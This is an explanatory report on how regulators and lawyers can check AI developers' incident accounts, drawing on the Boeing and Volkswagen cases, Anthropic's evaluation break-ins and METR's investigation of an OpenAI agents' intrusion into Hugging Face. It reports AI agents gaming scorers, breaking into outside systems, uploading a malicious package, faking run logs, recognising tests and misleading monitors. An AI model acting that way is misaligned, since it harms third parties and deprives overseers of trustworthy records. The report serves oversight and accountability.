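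The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA gave Boeing 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks (32%), and that by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). The Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

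An international review panel found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, for about 1,500 designees, or more than 60 per engineer. Boeing also paid the designees' salaries, creating the same kind of conflict of interest as a firm paying its own auditor. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". The company later settled two cases that included such allegations for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

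### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

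The FAA knew that MCAS existed. But according to the House committee, Boeing did not pass on several facts that would have changed how dangerous it looked:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a reaction within four seconds. At least four designees knew of this test.
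- In June 2013 employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a designee agreed.
- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the first crash.
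- In June 2016 a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed them, and the designee did not tell the FAA.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million to nearly $400 million in total.

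Still, much of this did not involve lying in answer to a question. No rule required Boeing to hand over the simulator result, and the committee found no proof that the company coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual. Boeing's chief project engineer for the aircraft told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds. If the FAA had questioned him, he could have given it false assurances without knowing they were false.

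The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the redesign, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not (Courthouse News, 2020). So part of the failure was that the FAA did not share information internally. The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

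The committee blames the FAA more harshly than the audit does. It accuses the agency of asking too few questions and of siding with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on the 787. The committee wanted new legislation, so it had a reason to stress the agency's faults. But it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the audit agrees with its central findings that the FAA misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's designees were not independent enough.

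### The prosecution of Boeing

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the terms. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, in the same range as what Boeing stood to owe Southwest alone.

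Mark Forkner, formerly the chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding the redesign from the FAA. He had written to a colleague in November 2016 that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The acquittal means that the prosecutors, who had his messages and the company's admission, could not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, not that the FAA had the full facts. When knowledge is spread across a large company, an agency may be able to show that an answer was badly incomplete but not that any one person meant to deceive it.

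In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November. Nearly five years after the charge, neither Boeing nor any of its employees had been convicted over MCAS.

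### Who could test, who wrote the question, and what exposed the gap

| | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test the product | The regulators, and anyone who could get hold of a car | Mostly Boeing; the FAA took part in some flight tests |
| Who wrote the question | The regulators, who published the test in advance | Largely Boeing, through its description of MCAS and its designees |
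| What exposed the gap | Road tests by a university | Two crashes, then investigators with access to internal records |
| What the regulator's engineers added | They disproved the company's explanations | They missed the danger, partly because they had not heard about the redesign |

Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly which tests regulators would run. The California Air Resources Board made more progress once it used a test that Volkswagen's software did not recognise. Boeing, by contrast, influenced what its regulator asked, because the Federal Aviation Administration let it decide how to describe MCAS. Calling MCAS an addition to an existing system drew fewer questions than calling it new software that could push the plane's nose down would have.

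Agencies that regulate AI could make both mistakes. A developer can train its model to do well on a fixed set of tests that an agency has announced, and it can define "loss of control" narrowly if the agency doesn't define the term.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Emissions are much easier to judge than most claims about AI safety. Regulators had a legal limit and a standard test, so emissions at 35 times the limit were indisputably high. No such number defines "adequate safeguards", so a developer whose filter did badly in an outside test could reply that the testers had chosen unrealistic attacks.

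However, Volkswagen was exposed because the same car produced two very different results, not because of the limit. The West Virginia engineers found that discrepancy without knowing that the software existed. An agency can look for similar discrepancies without any legal standard. If a developer reports that its filter blocks 98% of attacks, and an unannounced test of the same kind finds 60%, neither figure is illegal, but the agency can ask why they differ.

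AI is also cheaper to test than cars in one important way, because a developer or an agency with access can run thousands of identical copies of a model. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, then 3,000 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Repeating a test helps find a rare fault only if the test can trigger it. The university ran the standard laboratory test twice on one Volkswagen and three times on the other, and the cars' average emissions were well below the limit. Another 3,000 runs would have given the same false reassurance because the cars could recognise the test. Some AI models can recognise tests too. An agency can repeat an AI test far more easily than a drive around California, but it should use the extra runs to vary the conditions, as CARB did. For example, it could give a model the same task with and without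 signs that it is being evaluated.

Access is a harder problem. The university could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, and Volkswagen could not watch the tests or alter the cars overnight. An agency can test a public AI model through an ordinary account, but the developer may see the requests and can replace the model the next day. An agency that asks about an unreleased model is closer to the FAA's position, because only the developer can test the model unless the law gives the agency access.

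The car and aircraft regulators could also stop a company from selling a new product. Volkswagen confessed when it was about to lose approval for its 2016 diesels. American states do not approve AI models before release, and the European Commission can only in urgent cases block a model from the market during an investigation. An AI developer can therefore keep giving weak explanations for longer without losing sales.

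Finally, a plane crash is public, and independent investigators recover the flight recorders. But if an AI agent breaks into a company less alert than Hugging Face, outsiders may never know there is anything to investigate.

### Why the FAA's engineers were not enough

One could read the Boeing case simply as evidence for hiring more people. According to Insurance Journal (2021), the inspector general's audit found that the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to oversee Boeing's designees properly, and that its engineers struggled to combine certification with oversight. With twice as many engineers, the office would still have had more than 30 designees per engineer, but it might have reviewed MCAS itself.

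More engineers would not have been enough, though, because the ones responsible for certification had not heard about the redesign. A rule that Boeing must report every change to a system the FAA had already reviewed would have cost little and might have helped more than extra staff. An AI agency can likewise ask a developer to list what it changed between the version it tested and the version it released. The agency also has to get the answer to people who can interpret it. In the AI Office, for instance, a lawyer in the compliance unit may receive a reply that only someone in the safety unit can understand.

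Technical staff also need some independence from the company when they run their own tests. After the crashes, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The Senate Commerce Committee, whose investigation began with whistleblowers, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" those tests. If that is right, Boeing shaped the evidence even though the FAA ran the tests under intense public scrutiny.

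A regulator that does more audits does not necessarily learn more. From 2021 to 2023 the FAA exceeded its minimum number of audits at Boeing's 737 and 787 factories and suppliers, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The inspector general later questioned whether the audits could show that Boeing was following the rules.

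## What can lawyers and investigators check without technical staff?

An agency without engineers can find out which records a developer searched, whether its answer matches what it has told others, and who at the company vouches for it. These checks are enough to catch some serious errors. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, reported three break-ins, but Anthropic raised the number to four in September because its first search had missed a set of test transcripts. The invented Commission lawyer who asked how Anthropic knew there were only three was therefore asking about the right thing, though she could have worded the question better.

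### Writing a checkable question

"How do you know that there were only three?" lets the company choose what to count and where to look. A checkable version fixes the definition, the model versions, the period and the denominator:

> List every evaluation run between 1 January 2025 and 31 July 2026 in which one of your models connected to a computer that the written test plan did not allow. Include unreleased models, tests by contractors and connections that did no harm. For each run, give the date, the exact model version, the safeguards in use and the computers involved. State how many evaluation runs there were in total, how many you searched and how you chose them.

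A log can record a connection to a computer, but someone has to judge whether a model "broke in" or "lost control". Asking about recorded events produces a longer list, with many harmless entries. The lawyer may also pick a definition that makes little technical sense, since nobody at her agency can warn her. She could send the company a draft and ask what the definition would miss, but then she risks repeating the FAA's mistake of letting Boeing describe MCAS. It is probably safest to ask the company for two counts, one under her definition and one under its own, and for an explanation of the difference.

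In July, the most important question would have been how Anthropic picked the 141,006 runs it reviewed, in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". A lawyer can ask that without understanding networks. The break-ins happened because Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, did not know that some test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic again had to know which environments were connected to choose which runs to review. The transcripts it missed came from tests that also turned out to have internet access.

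### Records, searches and signatures

The lawyer should also ask for the logs of the listed runs, the exact instructions for the search, and the number of runs left after each step.

A demand for records can improve a company's answer before the agency reads any of them. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This is one case, and Anthropic was cooperating voluntarily, but it suggests that having to hand over records makes a company recheck them.

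Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The company reported finding the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out milder cases, so a lawyer should ask for those too.

She can also ask how good the search was. It found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, then, the result shows only that the catch rate is above about 47%. Anthropic also already knew about those four when it designed the search. For a better test, the lawyer could ask the company to hide 50 invented break-ins among the transcripts and have people who don't know where they are run the search. If they found all 50,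 the catch rate for incidents of that kind would very likely be above 94%.

A named person should then certify the answer. Alabama demanded a sworn statement that OpenAI's search was complete, but a company lawyer can sign that in good faith without knowing much about the search. It would be more useful for the person who ran the search to sign a description of what they did, which files they left out and what they couldn't determine. A senior executive could separately certify that nobody had told that person to narrow the search. The agency would then know whom to question, even where the penalty for a false certificate is small.

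### Comparing the answer with other records

Non-experts can often notice that two claims contradict each other, though it may take an expert to judge whether either is true. The sociologists Collins and Evans call this skill "discrimination" in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argue that people with minimal scientific understanding can judge whether a claim is consistent with itself and with the speaker's other claims, and whether it is worryingly self-serving.

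| Compare the answer with | Look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's model reports | The same test with a different result, model version or set of safeguards | The same company wrote both |
| Its safety framework | Promised steps that left no trace in the records | Vague promises |
| Its filings for investors | Risks that it described to investors but not to the agency | Standard warnings that fit any company |
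| Its answers to other agencies | Different counts or definitions | Confidentiality rules |
| Records of affected companies and contractors | Dates, actions and stolen data | Victims may have noticed nothing |
| Whistleblower reports | Documents that the company left out | One person's partial view |

Anthropic's July and September reports on its break-ins show what a comparison can reveal. The earliest incident was dated April in the first report and January in the second, and the number of problem runs rose from six to seven. Anthropic also withdrew an explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic announced these corrections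 itself, but a lawyer without technical help could have found the same differences by reading the two reports side by side.

Investor filings are useful because investors may sue a listed company that hides a serious risk from them. The company may therefore admit things in its filings that it plays down to a regulator. An agency can also ask the developer for copies of what it has told other agencies, which may be quicker than asking those agencies to share confidential files.

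Victims' records helped with Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion. They would have helped less with Anthropic, because the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. But other outsiders had traces of one attack, in which the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, and by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it. A lawyer could ask the registry for the times and the number of downloads and compare them with Anthropic's account. Irregular, which built the tests in all four incidents, is another possible source.

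A whistleblower can tell an agency which document to ask for. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from engineers, contractors and other insiders, and lets the Office send follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on a developer's model have a separate complaint channel, but it is not anonymous.

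Suppose an engineer reports that the testing team kept a list of environments with faulty isolation. The lawyer should ask whether the engineer saw the list or only heard about it, and then demand the list from the company. If only three people knew about it, naming it in the request could expose the engineer, so the lawyer should instead ask for all records of faults in test environments, which would include the list. The list is much better evidence than the engineer's report, because the engineer could be mistaken or have a grudge.

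Customers can help regulators check the products they use. *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national hotline where people would describe good and bad experiences with AI. Frazier concedes that callers may not be typical users and that someone would have to weed out fake reports. Callers might reveal that a chatbot's filter often fails in daily use, but they wouldn't know about a break-in during an internal test.

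### When a random sample is enough

An agency that has the logs but can't read them all might draw a random sample. Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed in July, four of which had attacked the same organisation. If an investigator had picked 300 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about

1 − (1 − 300/141,006)⁶ ≈ 1.3%

The investigator would have needed to sample about 15,400 runs for a 50% chance of including at least one problem run, and about 55,400 for a 95% chance. The problem runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of work by the model, so reading 55,400 logs of that kind would be impractical. A sample of any size would also have missed the fourth incident, which was evidently not among the 141,006 runs.

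Samples work much better for common failures. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor was switched on in more than 99% of tests. If it was off in 1% of them, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such test (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A paralegal could check the sample if the log has a field showing whether the monitor was on. The investigator, not the developer, should draw the sample from a numbered list of all tests.

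Rare failures need a targeted search, and a lawyer can often work out where to start. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, so after the first incident a lawyer could have asked for that contractor's other tests. If a victim has recorded the time of an attack and the address it came from, the lawyer can ask the developer to search its logs for both.

### AI tools for reading what the developer sends

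Lawyers have used software to sort large sets of documents for years, and many tools now use generative AI. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test on 45,004 documents from the American opioid litigation. A generative AI tool found 88% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, but only 29% of the documents it selected were relevant. In the established process, older software ranked the documents and junior lawyers made the final decisions. This process found 64% of the relevant documents, and 39% of those selected were relevant.

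Cormack and Grossman attribute most of generative AI's apparent advantage to disagreement between people. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that they had accepted. When Cormack and Grossman compared the methods on the same task, an older machine-learning method trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions did about as well as the AI tool. It took eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman developed the older method themselves, and the test covered a single, famous legal dispute. Still, the result suggests that a state office could search a developer's emails without expensive technology.

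AI document review tools are good at finding emails on a subject, grouping near-identical files and putting events in order. They are less reliable when a case depends on one document. If a tool misses 12% of relevant documents, it has roughly a one in eight chance of missing the email in which an engineer warned about the test environment. An investigator should therefore also search by hand for the names and dates that matter most.

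Unlike emails, run logs contain the model's own reasoning, which can mislead an AI tool reading them. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the log of the PyPI attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had done. An agency should therefore run its tool twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without.

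An agency should also avoid using a tool from the company it is investigating. Anthropic used Claude to look for Claude's break-ins, which is practical for an internal search. But an agency that used Claude to check that search might miss what the search missed. If the tool ran on Anthropic's servers, the company might also be able to see what the agency was looking for. And an agency without engineers couldn't rule out that a developer had trained its model to overlook problems in the developer's own records.

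A rival's model would avoid some of these problems, though the rival might want to see its competitor in trouble. That conflict of interest matters more for the documents the model doesn't flag than for those it does, which a lawyer can read herself. The older method has an advantage here because the agency can run it on its own computers.

### Choosing between experts

The records may still leave a dispute between specialists. Suppose a developer's engineer says that a monitor would have caught the break-in, and a former colleague disagrees. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to trust without becoming an expert. The philosopher discussed five kinds of evidence:

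- the arguments that each expert makes
- how many other experts agree
- credentials and the opinions of people who can judge expertise
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

A novice often can't tell whether an argument is right, but can see when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman treats this difference as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. A lawyer can reduce that risk by giving each expert the other's objections in writing.

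Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they rely on one another. Suppose an engineer would approve a sound safeguard 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, and the agency initially thinks the safeguard is equally likely to be either. The engineer's approval raises the probability that it is sound to 75%. A second, equally accurate engineer who independently agrees raises it to 90%, but one who simply repeats the first leaves it at 75%. Ten signatures from one team may therefore be little better evidence than one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general, but accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea.

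A novice can more easily check an expert's interests. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An agency should ask outside specialists about their interests too. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. A lawyer can ask a developer to predict, for example, how many times its models will reach the internet from a sealed test in the next three months, then check the number against the logs and outside reports. If the company is wrong several times in a row, she has good reason to doubt its next assurance.

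*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues that novices' attempts to settle such disputes don't reliably make their judgements better justified. That is a serious problem for a juror, who has to reach a verdict. An investigator can use weaker evidence, because at first she only has to decide which company, document or engineer to look at.

### Learning to talk with specialists

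An investigator who keeps questioning engineers should get better at it. Collins and Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", the ability to do specialists' work, from "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss it with them. Their main example is Collins, a sociologist who spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves and learned to argue with them about their detectors. According to a review in American Scientist, Collins could pass for an expert in conversation but could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

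In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) go further and argue that such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, though they present the strongest version of this idea as a bold conjecture. They also suspect that the skill fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with practitioners. That contact is awkward for an AI investigator because many practitioners work for the companies she investigates, and she might pick up their assumptions along with their vocabulary.

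Rost objects that this kind of expertise begins to fall short for frontier AI, and that Goldman's tests fail too because they depend on a community of human experts whom a novice can compare. A frontier model has no such peers, and its track record comes largely from tests it can learn to game.

This is a good objection to judging a model by what it says about itself, but most of the checks in this section examine people and records. Investigators can check an engineer's account of a search by talking to colleagues and rivals and looking at the engineer's track record. A model that games a test doesn't change PyPI's download records or the date on an email. Rost also points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works.

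The objection is much stronger when the agency wants to know why a model did something. If a lawyer had interviewed Anthropic's engineers in early August, they would probably have told her that the models had believed they were in a simulation. She could have understood them perfectly and still been given the wrong explanation. Anthropic revised that explanation after closer analysis, which included rerunning the models from points in the original logs. When it edited the evidence to make the PyPI environment look more real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and only unambiguous proof made the model stop. A lawyer could not have learned this from documents or specialists, because nobody had run the experiment yet.

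### Hard enough tests and good enough safeguards

A lawyer can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised and reported the results correctly, but not that the tests were hard enough. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted systems. A lawyer comparing documents would not have found that gap, because none of them mentioned such a test.

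An investigator without technical training can't tell from accurate numbers whether safeguards are good enough. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, the model behind the PyPI attack took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The investigator could check both figures against the logs, but even Anthropic finds it hard to say how worrying the 30% is, because the models may have recognised the simulation. To decide whether the company can safely run such tests again, the agency needs someone who can judge how realistic the simulation was and whether the new barriers would hold.

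## When can outside experts check the answers?

It takes someone who has built a simulation to judge whether one was realistic. An agency with no such staff can use an *outside assessor*, a third party that checks the developer's claims. The assessor has to be competent, but the agency should also find out who chose and paid the assessor, which records the assessor could see, and who could edit the report.

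### Who chooses the expert and who edits the report

An agency has the most control when it hires its own expert, because it chooses the questions and can give the expert any records it has obtained. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, with access to as much as the model's weights. A state attorney general can pay an expert to read run logs during an investigation, or to testify in a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI. But someone at the agency still has to write the instructions, and an expert asked only about a filter has no reason to look for a disconnected monitor.

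The EU's Scientific Panel could help check developers' answers. Under the AI Act, its 60 members must be independent of the developers and publicly declare their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons, which gives the Office grounds to test the model. They can also ask the Commission to demand information they need for their own work, and the Commission can appoint individual members to carry out a test. A lawyer in the Office who can't tell whether an answer is sufficient can therefore ask the panel. But the panel has no direct access to developers' records, so its members can judge an answer only if the Commission shows it to them.

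Developers also hire auditors and evaluators. This gets experts into the company without a legal fight, but it lets the developer write the contract. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes one contract that requires the evaluator to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information. Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and begun placing "embedded" assessors inside their companies.

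| Expert | Who chooses | Who pays | What they may see | Who may edit the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the agency | The agency | The agency | Whatever the agency has obtained | The agency |
| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission | The EU | Public information and what the Commission shares | The panel writes its own alerts |
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | What the contract or an audit law provides for | Often the developer, at least for confidential material |
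| Assessor inside the developer | The developer | Sometimes the developer; METR takes no payment | From selected files to nearly everything a safety employee sees | The assessor, subject to the developer's redactions |

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside check of a developer's account so far concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI agreed to let three researchers investigate, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

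The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they kept noting gaps in the data in their drafts. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that this set was incomplete, the company ran a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board, and the total rose to about 1,300. The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

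To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check for an agency to copy, because a company trying to deceive it would have to falsify both the messages and the transcripts in matching ways.

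Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Early accounts of the incident had described one agent. Many of the agents had been given hacking tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal answers.

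In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the run log, so that it showed one command while the computer ran another. The researchers noticed only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out having missed better fakes. A company could therefore give an agency every log in good faith, even if its own model had altered some of them.

Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the researchers could not read them all and gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers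 saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have caught it. If specialists with OpenAI's help had this much trouble, an agency should be suspicious of any quick review of a large incident, even one by experts it trusts.

### The questions it left open

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI added one of these itself, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether the planned fixes would work. They also did not cover the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

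Those subjects would matter most to a regulator. OpenAI could truthfully tell an agency that independent researchers had investigated the incident, and a hurried reader might conclude that they had found the company's safeguards adequate. An agency that receives an outside report should therefore read the list of exclusions before the findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. Both criticisms are fair, but Wijk and colleagues had already made them, and investigating by hand would have been impossible in six days. According to The Decoder, METR had written in July that a full investigation, including the root causes in training, could take weeks or months. It saw narrower first investigations as a way to get basic facts out sooner, and by that standard this one did well.

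METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did accept free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000, which it needed for the analysis. METR also needs good relations with the companies it studies, which created a subtler pressure. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But the admission shows that refusing a company's money doesn't make an assessor independent if the company can decide not to invite it back. An expert whom an agency sends in under a legal power has less reason to worry about losing access.

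OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they describe in the text. An agency does not have to settle for the published version. California could demand the private report in the lawsuit, and the AI Office could request it under Article 91 if it needed the report to assess compliance.

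### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more access in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. They worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and it had apparently become more flexible by 8 October.

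On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

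Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts here.
- In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- The top tier, which so far has only METR, adds access like an employee's.

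An agency that reads "independently evaluated" in a letter from Anthropic should ask which tier the evaluator was in, because an evaluator in the lowest tier may have found something it can't publish.

METR's study of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows what deep access can reveal. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff between mid-August and late October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes this project as separate from the new embedded programme. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could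 plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

The public sentence was a half-truth of the kind accounting researchers describe. It was accurate, but a reader was unlikely to guess from it that the figure was 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company did show METR the private version. But neither a lawyer nor an engineer could have found the discrepancy from public documents alone.

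METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence in it did not support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. An agency should ask its experts both whether the developer's conclusion is right and whether the evidence the developer sent supports it, because an answer is incomplete if the developer hasn't disclosed the reasons it is right.

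The arrangement's weakness is that outsiders must largely take METR's word. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster.

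That is a reasonable argument for keeping something out of the newspapers, but a much weaker one for keeping it from public officials who can protect it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined on 4 December. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Although a specialist had checked Anthropic's claims in detail, the committee still could not see the evidence.

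### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements provide for something narrower. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms at length, gives these details:

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
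|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second, broader assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
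| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

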